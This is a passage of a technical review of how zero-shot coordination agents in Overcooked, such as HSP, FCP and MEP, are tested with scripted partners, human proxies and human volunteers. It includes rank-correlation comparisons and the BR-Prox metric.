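| Onion Everywhere | 10 points for taking an onion from the dispenser, −10 for putting one in a pot | 4 |
| Dish Everywhere | 10 points for taking a dish from the dispenser, −10 for taking a soup from a pot | 6 |
| Tomato Placement (Distant Tomato) | 10 points for each tomato put in a pot | 12 |
| Tomato Placement (Many Orders) | 3 points for each tomato put in a pot | 12 |

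The tomato scripts are especially close to what HSP samples. In Distant Tomato, a partner gets 0, 10 or 20 points for taking a tomato from the dispenser and −5, 0 or 5 for taking an onion, so the sampled rewards tend to favour tomatoes. Half of them also subtract 10 points when the partner delivers a soup, which encourages it to leave delivery to someone else, as the script does.

The scripts that clutter the counters are a less direct match, because none of the weights rewards putting things on counters. But a cook can hold only one object at a time, so a partner that earns points for taking onions and loses points for putting them in pots has to leave each onion on a counter before taking the next.

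### New policies and new preferences

A test partner can be a new policy without having a new kind of preference. The Tomato Placement script is a new policy because it has its own routes, walks at random when stuck and was never in any method's training pool. But HSP's agent has probably encountered a preference for putting tomatoes in pots many times in training.

The event-based difference doesn't capture this distinction. A script that puts 24 tomatoes in pots is some distance from a trained partner that puts in 18, but it does more of the same thing, and the best response to both is similar. This may be why HSP's agent does so well in the kitchen where the scripts are furthest from its trained partners. Yu and colleagues take the score with Tomato Placement as a sign that the preference for tomatoes is "well captured by HSP".

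Even a new policy may add very little unfamiliar behaviour. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues compared MEP populations that differed in random seed, training settings and network design, and found that they learned similar behaviour. They warn that training and test partners produced by the same method tend to be alike, which makes the results less reliable.

Partners that aren't scripted can pose the same problem. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to infer a partner's habits from earlier games and choose a suitable response. It selects both the training partners and the test partners from one collection, created with randomly weighted event rewards. The model never trains with the test partners, but their preferences were generated in the same way as those of the training partners. By this standard, HSP's scripts are a more independent test, because a person wrote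 their rules.

### Did every method receive the tomato bonuses?

Every method's agent probably received the extra points for handling tomatoes in Distant Tomato. Giving them only to HSP's agent would have been unfair. Yu and colleagues say they used their list of reward-shaping events "during training of all methods". The only exception they mention is in the first stage, where HSP's partners with hidden rewards train without shaping. The tomato bonuses belong to the second stage, in which every method trains its ego agent.

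The same rule may still have helped HSP's agent more, because its pool included tomato cooks. The agent earns 10 points for fetching a useful tomato and 5 more for placing it well. If a partner has put the first tomato in a pot, an agent that adds the other two can earn 30 bonus points at the start of training and 15 at the end, compared with 20 for delivering the soup.

Training HSP and the baselines again without the three tomato terms would show how much of the gap depends on them.

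### Two readings of HSP's lead

On one reading, the comparison favours HSP because only its agent trained with partners whose preferences match those built into the scripts. The test would then break the condition that either all methods or none should be prepared for a partner's habit.

On the other reading, HSP deserves credit for that preparation. Yu and colleagues achieved it by drawing preferences at random, without copying the scripts. If real partners have such preferences, a method that prepares for them is better than one that assumes everyone plays for the score. Making the test equally unfamiliar to all methods would remove what HSP is supposed to improve.

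The scripts are good evidence that HSP's agent can work with a cook who insists on tomatoes and that the baseline agents can't. They are much weaker evidence that HSP's agent adapts better to unfamiliar partners in general, because this partner was less unfamiliar to it than to the baseline agents.

The second reading also depends on people having these preferences, and Yu and colleagues' games with volunteers provide some evidence that they do. In Distant Tomato, HSP's agent correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes per game to pots that already contained tomatoes, while the baseline agents added none. Some volunteers must therefore have left tomato pots for it to fill. But HSP's average score in that kitchen was no higher than FCP's, so the preference was either less common or less harmful to scores than games with the scripted partner suggest.

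### Habits outside the event list

Scripts with habits that HSP's weights can't express would help separate the two readings. In Asymmetric Advantages, for instance, a script could switch goals halfway through the game, putting onions in pots for 200 time steps and then only delivering soup. HSP's weights stay the same all game, so no set of weights it draws rewards this switch. The lemma about hidden rewards does cover such a script, because the players can observe the time and a reward could depend on it.

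The event-based difference would probably miss what is new about this script, because a cook who alternates between the two jobs could end the game with the same event counts. That cook would make a good control, since any extra loss of points with this script would come from the change of goal. Switching from onions to tomatoes would be less informative, because HSP's agent would have an advantage in the second half from having practised with tomato cooks.

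Two studies already change the partner within a game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), a new partner takes over exactly halfway through a test game. If the first partner was faster at one task, the new one is faster at the other. Half of the ego agent's training games also include a switch, at a random time. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* switches to a held-out partner with a different preference. A version of its agent that keeps its first estimate of the partner scores notably worse in the second half. When HSP is compared with the baselines, none of the methods should train with switches.

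A second script could respond late, acting on the kitchen as it was several time steps ago. It would carry an onion to a pot that the ego agent had just filled, or walk towards a square that was no longer free. Even the lemma doesn't cover late responses, because it assumes that a policy acts on the current state. Timing matters with people too. In their human study, Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's steps because volunteers felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner.

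*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds such partners more systematically, deriving their differences from human limits of perception and movement instead of preferences. Agents trained with these partners performed no worse when the procedure for generating partners changed, while FCP's agents got worse. The partners behave somewhat like real players but vary less, and the agents have not yet been compared in games with people.

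If HSP's lead comes only from preferences its agent met in training, the agent should lose about as many points as the baseline agents when a script changes its goal or responds late. If practice with odd partners has also taught the agent to watch what a partner does, it should lose fewer points than they do. Equal losses would not refute the assumption that people have preferences about onions and tomatoes, because these scripts test a different ability.

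A more direct test of the explanation would be to retrain HSP without hidden rewards for taking tomatoes or putting them in pots, then pair the new agent with Tomato Placement. If overlap explains the result, most of the 255-point lead in Distant Tomato should disappear. If the agent still kept onions out of the tomato pots, it would have learned something more general from its other partners.

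## What a partner that never adapts leaves out

A scripted cook reacts to the kitchen, for example by wandering off when every pot is full, but its rule never changes in response to how the ego agent plays. This makes the ego agent's problem much simpler than cooperating with a person.

### The partner as part of the kitchen

Suppose the partner has a fixed policy ρ, which takes action b in state s with probability ρ(b | s). If the ego agent takes action a, the next state is s′ with probability

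P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here P describes how the kitchen responds to both cooks' actions. The partner's action does not appear on the left-hand side, so the ego agent faces a single-agent problem. Knott and colleagues say that the other players then become "part of the environment". The proof of Lemma 5.1 takes the same step from the partner's side, treating the ego agent as part of the kitchen.

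The ego agent can't observe which ρ it is paired with, so the partner's type, z, is a hidden part of the state. It can estimate z from the partner's actions. After each action, it can multiply the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have acted that way, then rescale the results to add up to one. A trained network need not do this calculation explicitly, but it needs memory to do anything similar.

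The reduction also works for a partner that adapts, because Knott and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the history of the game. The partner's memory then becomes part of the hidden state, and the ego agent's actions can change it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) covers both cases by giving the partner's latent strategy, z, a transition rule that depends on both cooks' actions. With a scripted partner, z stays constant, so the ego agent can discover the partner's habit but cannot influence it.

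### What is left to learn

Suppose the ego agent is in Distant Tomato with a partner who is equally likely to be an onion cook or a tomato cook. Each type fetches the other type's ingredient one time in ten. If the partner fetches a tomato, the probability that it is a tomato cook rises from 50% to 90%, and a second tomato raises it to 99%. The ego agent should then help with tomato soup. Cooperating with a scripted partner requires only identifying its habit and responding to it.

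A person who likes tomatoes may adapt to the ego agent while the ego agent adapts to them. If the person sees the ego agent carrying an onion and switches to onions just as the ego agent switches to tomatoes, they still clash. An ego agent that always follows its partner does well with either script but may fail with a person who also follows their partner.

The ego agent could also signal to its partner, for example by waiting beside an empty pot with a tomato in hand. A person might understand the signal, but a script does not respond to it, so the agent wastes time by waiting. A test with scripts therefore penalises a habit that could be useful with people.

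After a misunderstanding, two people can both help fix the mistake. If the ego agent drops an onion into a pot of tomatoes, a human partner can clear the pot with a dish and start again. The Tomato Placement script never clears the pot, so the ego agent has to fix the mistake alone.

The volunteers who played with Yu and colleagues' agents cared about whether the pair could recover from a coordination failure. In Coordination Ring, what annoyed them most was that the players blocked each other. The two players had to agree temporarily on moving clockwise or counterclockwise, and only HSP's agent made way. The FCP and TrajDiv agents tended to wait by a pot with a plate and would neither take a detour nor let the person through.

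Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Lemma 5.1 covers only "non-adaptive and consistent" human policies, and they leave people who reason about their partner's thinking to future work. They also note that people told to score highly may simply adapt to the AI's strategy, so for that part of their human study they examined the players' behaviour as well as their scores.

### One routine can suit several partners

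A good score with a scripted partner doesn't prove that the ego agent identified the partner's habit. In the Button Game of Gessler and colleagues, Bob can use one fixed rule with every Alice. The planning agent of Knott and colleagues passed most of the memory tests with almost no memory.

In Distant Tomato, an agent could follow a similar rule, adding whatever ingredient the pot already contains and serving any finished soup. This would work with both the onion script and the tomato script, and the agent wouldn't need to estimate who its partner is. HSP's agent could have earned much of its high score with Tomato Placement this way.

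The rule doesn't determine what to do when the pots are empty. A test of inference could therefore start from an empty kitchen, once after the partner has fetched onions and once after it has fetched tomatoes. If the ego agent acts the same way in both cases, it isn't using what it saw.

Yu and colleagues found that MEP's ego agent worked better with a memory than without one. This suggests the history of the game is useful, but it doesn't show which part of that history the agent uses.

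### When agents come to model their partners

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* examines the ego agent's memory. The partners can prepare ingredients or serve soup, and differ in how many time steps they must wait between actions on each task. The ego agent has an extra action that tells the partner which of the two tasks to do. Training rewards the ego agent for soup and, early on, for some useful steps, but never for predicting anything about the partner.

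The study compares this agent with three others: one without a memory, one that trained with a single partner, and one that trained with the full range of partners but couldn't direct them. To find out what each memory contained, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the partner's speed from the network's internal numbers. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as the game went on, most of all for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could direct them. That agent also scored higher than the memoryless and single-partner agents, and tended to give partners the task they were faster at.

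The agent that couldn't direct its partners had the weakest record of their speeds, weaker even than that of the agent that trained with only one partner, probably because it had less use for the information. The researchers also found that a faster ego agent was under less pressure to learn about its partners and settled on a policy that ignored their abilities. An agent can therefore play well without modelling its partners.

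When the partner changed halfway through a game, the rate of soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested. The ego agent mostly assigned each partner to the task that partner did faster, so it had revised its estimate of the partner during the game.

All these partners had fixed policies, which shows that an agent can learn to identify partners without ever meeting one that adapts. The study is less informative about influence between people, because the partners always obeyed. It also gives another reason to choose test partners that call for different responses, as in ZSC-Eval. An ego agent gains little from telling two partners apart if the same routine works with both.

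### Changing the partner halfway

TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, keeps an explicit estimate of its partner's strategy. It sorts recorded play into clusters, each representing a strategy, and learns a response to each. During a game, every cluster predicts the partner's next action. Clusters that predict well gain weight, and the agent plays the response to the cluster with the most weight.

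After each update, TALENTS also applies a *fixed-share* rule to the weight w of each cluster:

w ← (1 − α)w + α/K

No cluster's weight can fall below α/K, where K is the number of clusters and α is a small number. Suppose there are two clusters, and the right one assigns each of the partner's actions twice the probability that the wrong one does. Without this minimum, the odds in favor of the right cluster after 1,200 steps are 2¹²⁰⁰ to 1. If the partner then switches to the other strategy, the agent needs another 1,200 steps to bring the odds back to even. With α = 0.01, the smaller weight is at least 0.005, and eight steps are enough.

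When a new partner took over at step 1,200, halfway through the game, a version of TALENTS without sharing failed to update its estimate and earned less in the second half. This is better evidence of inference than a single high score, because it shows that performance depends on having the right estimate.

The swap still doesn't test mutual adjustment, because neither partner adapts and the change comes at a set time, whatever the ego agent has done. The fixed-share rule's mathematical guarantee covers only predictions in the game that was actually played. With an adaptive partner, a different response from the ego agent would have led to a different game.

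TALENTS also did well with partners who could adapt. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA and teams with an agent trained simply to respond to the whole pool. The scores don't measure how much of the adapting the people did.

### High scores with little teamwork

A team can score well even if one player does most of the adapting, or if the two barely work together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures teamwork separately from the score. It counts *constructive interdependencies*, which are pairs of actions in which one player's action makes the other's possible. For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. This counts only if the onion ends up in a soup, not if the cooks merely pass it back and forth.

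The agents tested were each trained with FCP, MEP, HSP or COLE, another method that uses a pool of partners. They played in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can. Their partners were copies of themselves, models standing in for people, 36 human participants and, in Counter Circuit only, a script that passes onions over the counter.

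The table gives average results with people. A handover is "ignored" when the person puts down something the agent could use and the agent doesn't take it.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive pairs | Ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive pairs | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
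| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Score and teamwork were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). Score was also a poor guide to teamwork in Counter Circuit self-play. COLE and HSP both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP's averaged 1.8.

The kitchen's layout largely explains the strong correlation in Forced Coordination, where three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup and all four agents average about four constructive pairs per soup. The weak correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative, because it shows that a score there is a poor indicator of whether the cooks passed things to each other.

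But passing things is only one kind of teamwork. The measure doesn't count making way in a corridor, and a person who puts an onion down may not be offering it. More handovers also don't guarantee more soup. When Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive interdependencies during training, the number of interdependencies rose but the task score stayed about the same.

The agents did very badly with the onion-passing script. COLE's agents scored 36 and MEP's scored 43, with fewer than two constructive pairs per game. If both cooks had followed the plan, there would have been more than four. HSP's and FCP's agents ignored every onion and scored zero.

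Biswas and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to recognise a cooperative partner. But a cook in Counter Circuit can make soup alone, so the scores of zero suggest a more basic fault. The agents may have got stuck among the onions on the counters because their training hadn't covered such states. The result also conflicts with that of Yu and colleagues, whose HSP agent scored nearly 150 with a script that puts onions on the middle counter. Differences in training or in the scripts could explain the conflict, so neither result is enough to judge HSP in general.

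### What a script isolates

Biswas and colleagues warn that people can hide a poor agent's faults by compensating for them. A script doesn't compensate, so if two ego agents play enough games with the same script and get different scores, the difference must come from the agents.

A script follows the same rule every time. Games will still differ because the ego agents create different situations, but a researcher can restart any game from the same state with the same random numbers. People change with practice, and in the scoring part of Yu and colleagues' study, each volunteer played 24 games with four agents and could have learned something from one agent before playing with the next.

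These are good reasons to use scripts for testing how an agent responds to a known habit. A fixed script still leaves out the partner's adaptation to the agent, but a program can supply some of that adaptation too. Chirra and colleagues say that existing methods for zero-shot coordination "under-coordinate" because they adopt fixed strategies and don't form conventions with new partners during play. The programs that their coding agents wrote did well even in the OvercookedV2 kitchens that require forming such conventions, and the researchers take this as evidence that the programs adapt to each other.

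A tester could therefore write two versions of a tomato cook. The rigid version always fetches tomatoes. The responsive version starts with tomatoes, then fetches whichever ingredient the ego agent carried last. An ego agent that always fetches onions would do badly with the rigid version but well with the responsive one, which would switch to onions. An ego agent that always copies its partner would do well with the rigid version, but with the responsive one, both might keep switching ingredients as each copies the other. Both versions are repeatable, and together they would show whether an agent relies on its partner to adapt and whether it can settle on a plan with a partner that does.

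## Whether results with scripts carry over to people

A repeatable, revealing script can still be a poor guide to how an agent will do with people. Yu and colleagues tested FCP, MEP, TrajDiv and HSP with both scripts and volunteers in the same kitchens, so their data allow a direct comparison.

### The study with volunteers

The study had 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. More than 90% of them had never played Overcooked. In the first stage, each volunteer played freely with all four agents, with no time limit, and then ranked them by helpfulness. In the second stage, the researchers told the volunteers to score as high as they could. Each volunteer played 24 games, three with each agent in each starting position, for a total of 72 scored games per method in each kitchen.

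The researchers slowed the agents down for the volunteers, so scores with people are not on the same scale as scores with scripts. Only the ranking of the methods and the rough size of the gaps between them can be compared.

The volunteers had also practised with the agents before the scored games, so unlike a script, they could learn to avoid an agent's weaknesses. Someone who had watched an agent spoil a tomato soup during practice could stick to onions later, and the fault would then barely affect the score.

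### Comparing the rankings

The table shows the average scores with people in the second stage, combining both starting positions. It leaves out Asymmetric Advantages, where TrajDiv and HSP have the same average (318.8) and the same spread (48.97) in the second position, probably because of a copying error.

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 |
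| Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 |
| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| Many Orders | 316.9 | 320.6 | 323.6 | 382.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. With *n* methods, and *d* for the difference between a method's two ranks, the formula is

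r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For four methods this simplifies to r = 1 − Σd²/10. In Counter Circuit, for example, HSP ranks first and MEP second both with people and with the Onion Everywhere script. FCP ranks third with people and fourth with the script, while TrajDiv ranks fourth with people and third with the script. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so r = 0.8.

Yu and colleagues don't report these correlations, so the values below were calculated from their published averages. "HSP's lead" is its score minus the best score among the other three methods.

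| Kitchen | Script | Order with the script | r with people's order | HSP's lead, script | HSP's lead, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Onion Everywhere | MEP, HSP, TrajDiv, FCP | 0.8 | −3 | −1 |
| Coordination Ring | Dish Everywhere | HSP, TrajDiv, MEP, FCP | 0.0 | 8 | −1 |
| Counter Circuit | Onion Everywhere | HSP, MEP, TrajDiv, FCP | 0.8 | 19 | 21 |
| Counter Circuit | Dish Everywhere | HSP, TrajDiv, FCP, MEP | 0.2 | 21 | 21 |
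| Distant Tomato | Tomato Placement | HSP, TrajDiv, MEP, FCP | −1.0 | 255 | −17 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato Placement and Delivery | HSP, MEP, FCP, TrajDiv | −0.4 | 54 | −17 |
| Many Orders | Tomato Placement | HSP, FCP, TrajDiv, MEP | 0.4 | 35 | 59 |
| Many Orders | Tomato Placement and Delivery | FCP, MEP, HSP, TrajDiv | −0.8 | −5 | 59 |

The eight correlations average zero. This is weak evidence against testing with scripts, because four methods can be ordered in only 24 ways, and two unrelated orders have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. Each kitchen also had only 12 players, and their scores varied widely. In Distant Tomato, the standard deviations range from 59 to 82 points, while the four methods' average scores are within 17 points of each other. If those standard deviations are across games and the games are independent, the difference between two methods' averages has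 a standard error of about 12 points. The exact reversal in that kitchen could easily be due to chance.

The gaps are clearer in Counter Circuit and Many Orders, where HSP's leads with people are more than four times their standard errors by the same rough calculation. HSP also comes first with three of the four scripts in those kitchens, and is only 5 points behind with the fourth. In Counter Circuit, its lead is about the same size with scripts as with people.

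But HSP comes first in six of the eight script tests, so the script results are likely to match the human results wherever HSP also wins with people. The scripts do badly at the harder task of predicting which kitchens HSP helps in. Its largest lead with a script, by far, is in Distant Tomato, where it has no lead with people. In Many Orders, where its lead with people is largest, it has a moderate lead with one script and none with the other.

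### Why the tomato result disappeared

The volunteers seldom left tomatoes in a pot for their partner to add to, a situation the Tomato Placement script creates constantly. They had been asked for high scores, and onion soup is the faster way to score in Distant Tomato. With people, the three baseline agents made about 0.4 wrong placements per game in pots that already held tomatoes, and HSP's agent made about 0.2. Each agent and its partner delivered around 16 soups per game, so an occasional spoiled pot could change the total only slightly.

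HSP's agent was still the only one that helped with tomato soup. It made 1.41 correct placements per game, and a pot that already holds a tomato has room for at most two more, so the agent helped with roughly one tomato soup per game.

This help may have lowered HSP's score. In games where the person preferred onions, HSP averaged 340 points, close behind FCP's 344. Over all games, HSP's average was 21 points lower, at 319, while FCP's was only 8 points lower. A volunteer whose partner helped with tomatoes may have kept cooking them, while one whose partner kept adding onions may have given up and switched to the faster soup. Yu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, HSP lost points by doing what the person wanted.

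The correlation with the Tomato Placement script also depends on how one ranks the agents in the human games.

| How to rank the agents with people | Order | r with Tomato Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all games | FCP, MEP, TrajDiv, HSP | −1.0 |
| Average score, person prefers onions | FCP, HSP, TrajDiv, MEP | −0.2 |
| Fewest wrong placements | HSP, FCP, TrajDiv, MEP | 0.4 |

The baselines' wrong placements differ by at most 0.04 per game, so their order in the last row means little. HSP's first place there is more informative, because the scripted test also indicated that HSP was the agent least likely to ruin a tomato soup. The scripted test revealed a real difference in how the agents behave, but its results greatly overstated the effect of that difference on scores in games where people were trying to win.

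### What the volunteers preferred

The rankings from free play favour HSP much more than the scores do. For each pair of agents, Yu and colleagues took the share of volunteers who ranked A above B and subtracted the share who ranked B above A. With 12 volunteers in a kitchen, one person swapping A and B changes this figure by 2/12, or about 0.17. Volunteers preferred HSP to every other agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. In Distant Tomato, they commonly agreed that HSP's agent was the best partner, although it later had the lowest average score there.

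Their comments about the other kitchens fit the scores better. In Many Orders, most participants said that only HSP's agent served soup from all three pots, while the others ignored the middle pot even when the person tried to use it. The counts support this, with HSP's agent taking 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot and no other agent taking more than about 2. In Counter Circuit, only HSP's agent could both pass and receive onions over the counter.

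Yu and colleagues treat human feedback as the fundamental measure, arguing that a person with a strong preference may choose a plan that scores poorly. That is reasonable if the assistant is meant to fit in with what its user wants. For a team that needs as many soups as possible, the score is the better measure, and by that measure HSP has no advantage in Distant Tomato.

The two stages differ in both instructions and measure, so the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. The volunteers may have liked HSP's agent because free play let them cook tomatoes, or because a ranking reflects helpfulness that isn't measured by a score. A follow-up could ask half of the volunteers to score highly and the other half to cook whatever they like, then collect scores and rankings from both groups. A third group could be told to use tomatoes whenever possible, as the script does. If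 the baseline agents still kept up with HSP in that group, people must be able to work around the fault in a way that the script can't.

### How well other test partners predict human results

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for three other kinds of test partner: their own trained partners with preferences, human proxies, and self-play agents. They recruited 152 people and kept data from 145. Each person played one game with each of seven agents in Coordination Ring and in Counter Circuit, in random order. Pay depended partly on performance, with a bonus for reaching 160 points in a kitchen, so these players also had a reason to score well.

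The comparison with test partners covers five of the seven methods: HSP, MEP, FCP, COLE and plain self-play. The middle column gives the published correlations with the human ranking, and the last column gives the correlations recalculated without self-play.

| Kitchen | Test partners | r, five methods | r, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 0.80 |
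| Coordination Ring | Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval partners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxies | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Self-play comes last with people and with every kind of test partner. Any sensible test would rank it last, so including it raises the correlations without showing whether a test can distinguish the better methods. Without self-play, the ranking by ZSC-Eval partners in Counter Circuit matches the human ranking as well as before, but the ranking by self-play agents is nearly the reverse of the human one. With self-play agents as partners, COLE comes first and HSP fourth, and with people the two swap places.

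The perfect match in Counter Circuit is the best result for any test partner here, but it covers only four or five methods in one kitchen. In Coordination Ring, human proxies did as well as the ZSC-Eval partners. Wang and colleagues also found that the players' rankings of the agents were generally consistent with the scores. This agreement doesn't explain the puzzling result in Distant Tomato, because these kitchens have only onion soup and leave less room for a person's preferences to conflict with the score.

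The comparison included no scripts. The ZSC-Eval partners are the most similar to scripts because they also have strong preferences, but most of their rewards still encourage them to deliver soup. Their success is therefore stronger evidence for testing with varied preferences than for testing with a partner that does only one thing.

### Scripts and proxies in the same kitchens

The HSP study allows a small comparison of scripts with human proxies, because its four methods also played with the proxies in the onion kitchens. With both positions combined, the ranking with proxies is MEP, FCP, HSP, TrajDiv in Coordination Ring and MEP, HSP, FCP, TrajDiv in Counter Circuit. Each ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking with people. In each kitchen, the ranking with the Onion Everywhere script matches the ranking with people as well as the proxies' does, and the ranking with Dish Everywhere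 matches it less well.

Two tests can correlate equally well with results from people but rank different methods wrongly. In Counter Circuit, the Onion Everywhere script puts the two weakest methods, FCP and TrajDiv, in the wrong order. The proxies do the same with the two strongest, placing MEP 3 points ahead of HSP, whereas HSP led MEP by 21 points with people. The script is therefore more useful for choosing an agent to deploy, though the proxies are better for comparing FCP with TrajDiv.

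Wang and colleagues found the same error. In their Counter Circuit test, MEP ranked first and HSP third with proxies, but the two swapped places with people, probably because the proxies seldom pass onions over the middle counter. A script that leaves onions on the counters gives the ego agent many to pick up, so it rewards the skill that helped HSP's agent with people.

### Studies with people disagree too

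Results with a test partner can't be expected to match results with people perfectly if the results of two studies with people differ. Both studies include HSP, MEP and FCP, three methods that use pools of partners.

In Coordination Ring, Yu and colleagues ranked the methods MEP, HSP, FCP from best to worst, and Wang and colleagues ranked them MEP, FCP, HSP. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues ranked them HSP, MEP, FCP, and Wang and colleagues ranked them HSP, FCP, MEP. In each layout, the two rankings have the same best method but reverse the other two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5.

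The results of Biswas and colleagues, who measured teamwork with 36 people, differ much more. Their order in Counter Circuit was COLE, MEP, HSP, FCP, while Wang and colleagues found HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE for the same four methods. The correlation between these two human rankings is −0.8, as bad as the worst result for self-play agents in the ZSC-Eval comparison.

Differences between players probably explain only part of this. HSP and FCP are training methods, and the agents they produce also depend on the code, the amount of training and the random seed. Speed and instructions can also change the result. A single human study therefore ranks particular agents under particular conditions. To find out whether scripts predict human results, researchers need to test the same trained agents with both scripts and people, as Yu and colleagues did, and ideally repeat the human tests with new volunteers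 to see how much the ranking changes by chance.

### Cross-play, proxies and people in two studies from 2026

Two later studies compare cross-play, human proxies and people. In both, the researchers' own method comes first overall in all three tests.

Zhang and colleagues call their method of varying both the kitchen and the partners Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). It had the highest average over the five original layouts, both in cross-play and with proxies. In the human study, each of 73 participants was assigned either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit and played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the other methods in both kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

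State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), the method of Kang and colleagues, penalizes training partners for coming close to a chosen game state, so they learn other ways to do the task. In the human study, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five kitchens. They didn't know which method they were playing with. SBC scored highest in every kitchen, both with proxies and with people. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination. In cross-play, it was first in four kitchens and within 6 points of first in the fifth.

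The two rankings agree on first place but differ below it. The next table compares the average cross-play score over the five kitchens, calculated from the published scores, with the average number of deliveries per game with people. E3T trains with a copy of the ego agent that sometimes acts at random.

| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries with people |
|---|---|---|
| SBC | 279 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
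| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

E3T scored lower than FCP in cross-play in all five kitchens, but people paired with E3T made nearly twice as many deliveries as people paired with FCP. A researcher who used cross-play to choose between the two would have picked the worse partner for these participants.

One possible reason is that people, many of them beginners, make moves that a trained partner never would. E3T trains its agent with a partner that makes such moves, but cross-play pairs the agent only with other trained agents. SBC, the other of the two best methods with people, also adds random actions to its training partners. Cross-play is also limited because each method plays with partners of its own kind, so a low score may reflect weak partners as well as a weak ego agent. Tests with scripts, proxies or people at least give every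 method the same partners.

The agreement about the winner is also easier to achieve than it looks. SBC was far ahead in cross-play, and Kang and colleagues had tuned its settings for each kitchen. The competing methods may have been weaker than they could have been, since MEP's training pool had only four policies, compared with 36 in the HSP study. Researchers also tend to run an expensive human study only after their method does well in simulation, so methods that do well in simulation but fail with people may rarely be published.

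Neither study tested scripts. Adding a few to the SBC comparison would take little work, because the agents already exist and the human results are known. A script that sometimes makes random moves would be especially useful. If E3T beat FCP with that script, as it did with people, that would support the explanation that practice with erratic partners matters. The script test would also have revealed a difference that cross-play did not.

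## How to report a change in partner behaviour

Suppose a researcher adds scripted partners to the comparison by Kang and colleagues, and an agent scores 150 with one of the scripts. That score could be excellent or poor, depending on the highest score possible with that script. A useful report separates the points that the partner made impossible to earn from those that the ego agent could have earned but didn't.

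### Scores relative to what a partner allows

Wang and colleagues object to averaging returns over partners for two reasons. An average return has no standard of comparison, so it doesn't show how well an agent's skill carries over to unfamiliar partners. It also doesn't account for differences in the scores that partners allow, so the most helpful partners tend to dominate the average.

Their alternative is *best-response proximity* (BR-Prox). For an ego agent π and one partner ρ, it is

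BR-Prox(π, ρ) = J(π, ρ) / J(BR(ρ), ρ)

where BR(ρ) is the best response to that partner. A value of 1 means that no agent could have scored higher with this partner, and 0.5 means that the ego agent earned half of the possible points. With several partners, the tester calculates each ratio separately and then combines them.

The two measures can rank the agents differently. In this invented example, one partner allows a score of 400 and the other only 120.

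| Partner | Best possible score | Agent A | Agent B | A's BR-Prox | B's BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 400 | 360 | 280 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Difficult | 120 | 48 | 108 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 260 | 204 | 194 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Agent A leads by 80 points with the helpful partner, which is 20% of the maximum score with that partner. Agent B leads by 60 points with the difficult partner, which is 50% of the maximum there. A therefore has the higher mean return, but B has the higher mean BR-Prox.

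Both averages are correct. If both partners are equally common and only the number of soups matters, A is the better choice. BR-Prox is more useful for judging how well an agent works with different strangers, because A's mean return is high despite its poor result with the difficult partner.

The ratio also makes unfamiliar scores easier to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' football game, HSP's agent averaged only 0.40 goals per episode but had a BR-Prox of 0.80. Self-play averaged 0.09 goals and had a BR-Prox of 0.20. The two measures ranked the seven methods almost identically, so scaling the scores doesn't always change the conclusion.

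### What the summary figures leave out

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios using the *interquartile mean*. They drop the lowest and highest quarters of the values and average the rest, so a few extreme results can't dominate.

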